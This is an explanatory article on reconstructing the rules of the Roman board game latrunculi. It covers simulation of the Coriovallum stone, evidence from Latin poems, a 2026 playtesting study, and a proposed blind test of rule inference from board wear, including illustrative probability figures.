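This openness lets a reader accept the two-sided capture, which Ovid and Martial support, and reject the details that Locus Ludi chose to make play fluent. Simulation could show, for example, whether the Seneca variant makes games drag on, but not whether Romans tolerated long games.

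Simulation may be more useful when applied to the poems, because some describe what happened in a game. *Ludus Latrunculorum Reconstructed*, a conference abstract, proposes several possible rulesets and tests which ones lead to the strategies described in Latin literature. The reasoning is similar to that used for the Coriovallum stone, but it compares simulated play with those strategies instead of with wear.

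The poem in praise of Piso describes events that researchers could count in games simulated under different rules. One piece captures its attacker while running away. Another seems trapped on both sides but is itself blocking two enemies. Piso wins after losing only one or two pieces, or none.

The apparently trapped piece might even help show whether a player can safely move a piece between two enemy pieces, a rule that Locus Ludi considers undocumented. If such a move led to immediate capture, the manoeuvre would be hard to carry out. The evidence is slight, though, because the poet wanted to flatter Piso rather than write a manual.

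### What people invent for the same board

In a playtesting experiment published in June 2026, Tsilogiannis and colleagues studied what people do with the equipment for latrunculi when they have no rules. Three groups of four, mostly design students, worked with handmade boards of 6 × 7 and 10 × 9 squares. After each session, one player taught the game to a newcomer, and the new pair could change it.

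The sessions produced five families of games, with 14 versions in all. The researchers rated each version for the coherence of its rules and for its agreement with the evidence for latrunculi. Five versions received a "high" rating for coherence, but only two of those received "somewhat high" for agreement with the evidence, and none of the 14 received "high".

Capture by surrounding a piece appeared in three of the five families. The idea may come naturally to people, but these players already knew modern games, and some compared what they were doing to go.

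The kit also misled several groups, who built their game around its tower-shaped "leader" piece. Specialists now think this piece was probably not part of latrunculi. The Heerlen researchers face a similar risk in choosing how to read the lines on the stone. If their reading is wrong, they may find good rules for a board that nobody used.

### Later applications

The Digital Ludeme Project has ended, but researchers still use Ludii to study games through a European network called GameTable, according to *Scalable Board Expansion within a General Game System* (Sacré, 2025). Besides the latrunculi study, Sacré mentions an analysis of the French Military Game, an 11-point hunt game. Its rules were never lost, since Lucas published the game in 1887.

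Éric Piette has proposed a clay table from El-Mahasna in Egypt as the next object to study, but there are no results yet. Clay wears differently from limestone, so the researchers would need new comparison surfaces. Rules taken mainly from Scandinavian hare games would also be a poor starting point for an Egyptian object. It would make sense to test how often the method correctly reconstructs the rules of known games before applying it to another unknown one.

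### A blind test

The method still needs a trial on worn boards with known rules. Ancient three men's morris boards are imperfect for this, because their owners may have played other games on them and any specialist would recognise the pattern. New boards would avoid both problems:

1. A coordinator has the Heerlen pattern cut into 15 blocks of Norroy limestone.
2. For each of 12 blocks, the coordinator draws a type of game at random: blocking, alignment or capture. Volunteers play a game of that type with glass counters until the surface is measurably worn.
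3. Someone rubs the lines on the other three blocks with a mason's stone.
4. The analysts choose their candidate rules and matching criteria before they see any of the blocks. They include equal numbers of each type of game.
5. The analysts receive the blocks with only a code number on each. For every block they name a type of game or answer "not a game", and list the rulesets that match.
6. The coordinator reveals the answers and counts the successes.

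If volunteers cannot play enough games to wear the stone, a machine could repeat their recorded moves with the same counters.

Someone guessing among the three types would get four of the 12 played blocks right on average, and eight or more only about 2% of the time, so eight correct answers would be good evidence that the method works better than chance.

The kind of mistake matters as well. For Coriovallum, the important figure is how often the analysts say "blocking" when the volunteers played something else. If blocking and non-blocking games are equally likely to begin with, the chance that the answer "blocking" is correct is

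$$P=\frac{h}{h+f},$$

where *h* is how often the analysts say "blocking" for real blocking games and *f* is how often they say it for other games. Two invented results, from a larger trial, show the difference:

| Blocking games called "blocking" | Other games called "blocking" | Chance that "blocking" is correct |
|---|---|---|
| 8 of 10 | 1 of 10 | 89% |
| 8 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 57% |

Both methods recognise blocking games equally well, but the second method's answer is hardly better than chance. The original Coriovallum list could easily have the same problem, because it consisted mostly of variants of a single blocking game. Repeating the test with that list would show how much this imbalance matters.

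The coordinator should also check whether the true ruleset is among the matches and how many others match, because keeping the true one shows little if the analysts have also kept most of the wrong ones.

A cheaper trial could use a web browser instead of a stone. Volunteers would play secretly assigned games while the software counted their moves along each line. The coordinator would blur the counts to imitate uneven wear and pass them to the analysts. This would test the matching and the assumption that software agents move like people, though not whether glass counters smooth limestone. The browser trial should come first, because analysts who cannot identify a game from nearly complete move counts have little chance of identifying it from a worn surface.
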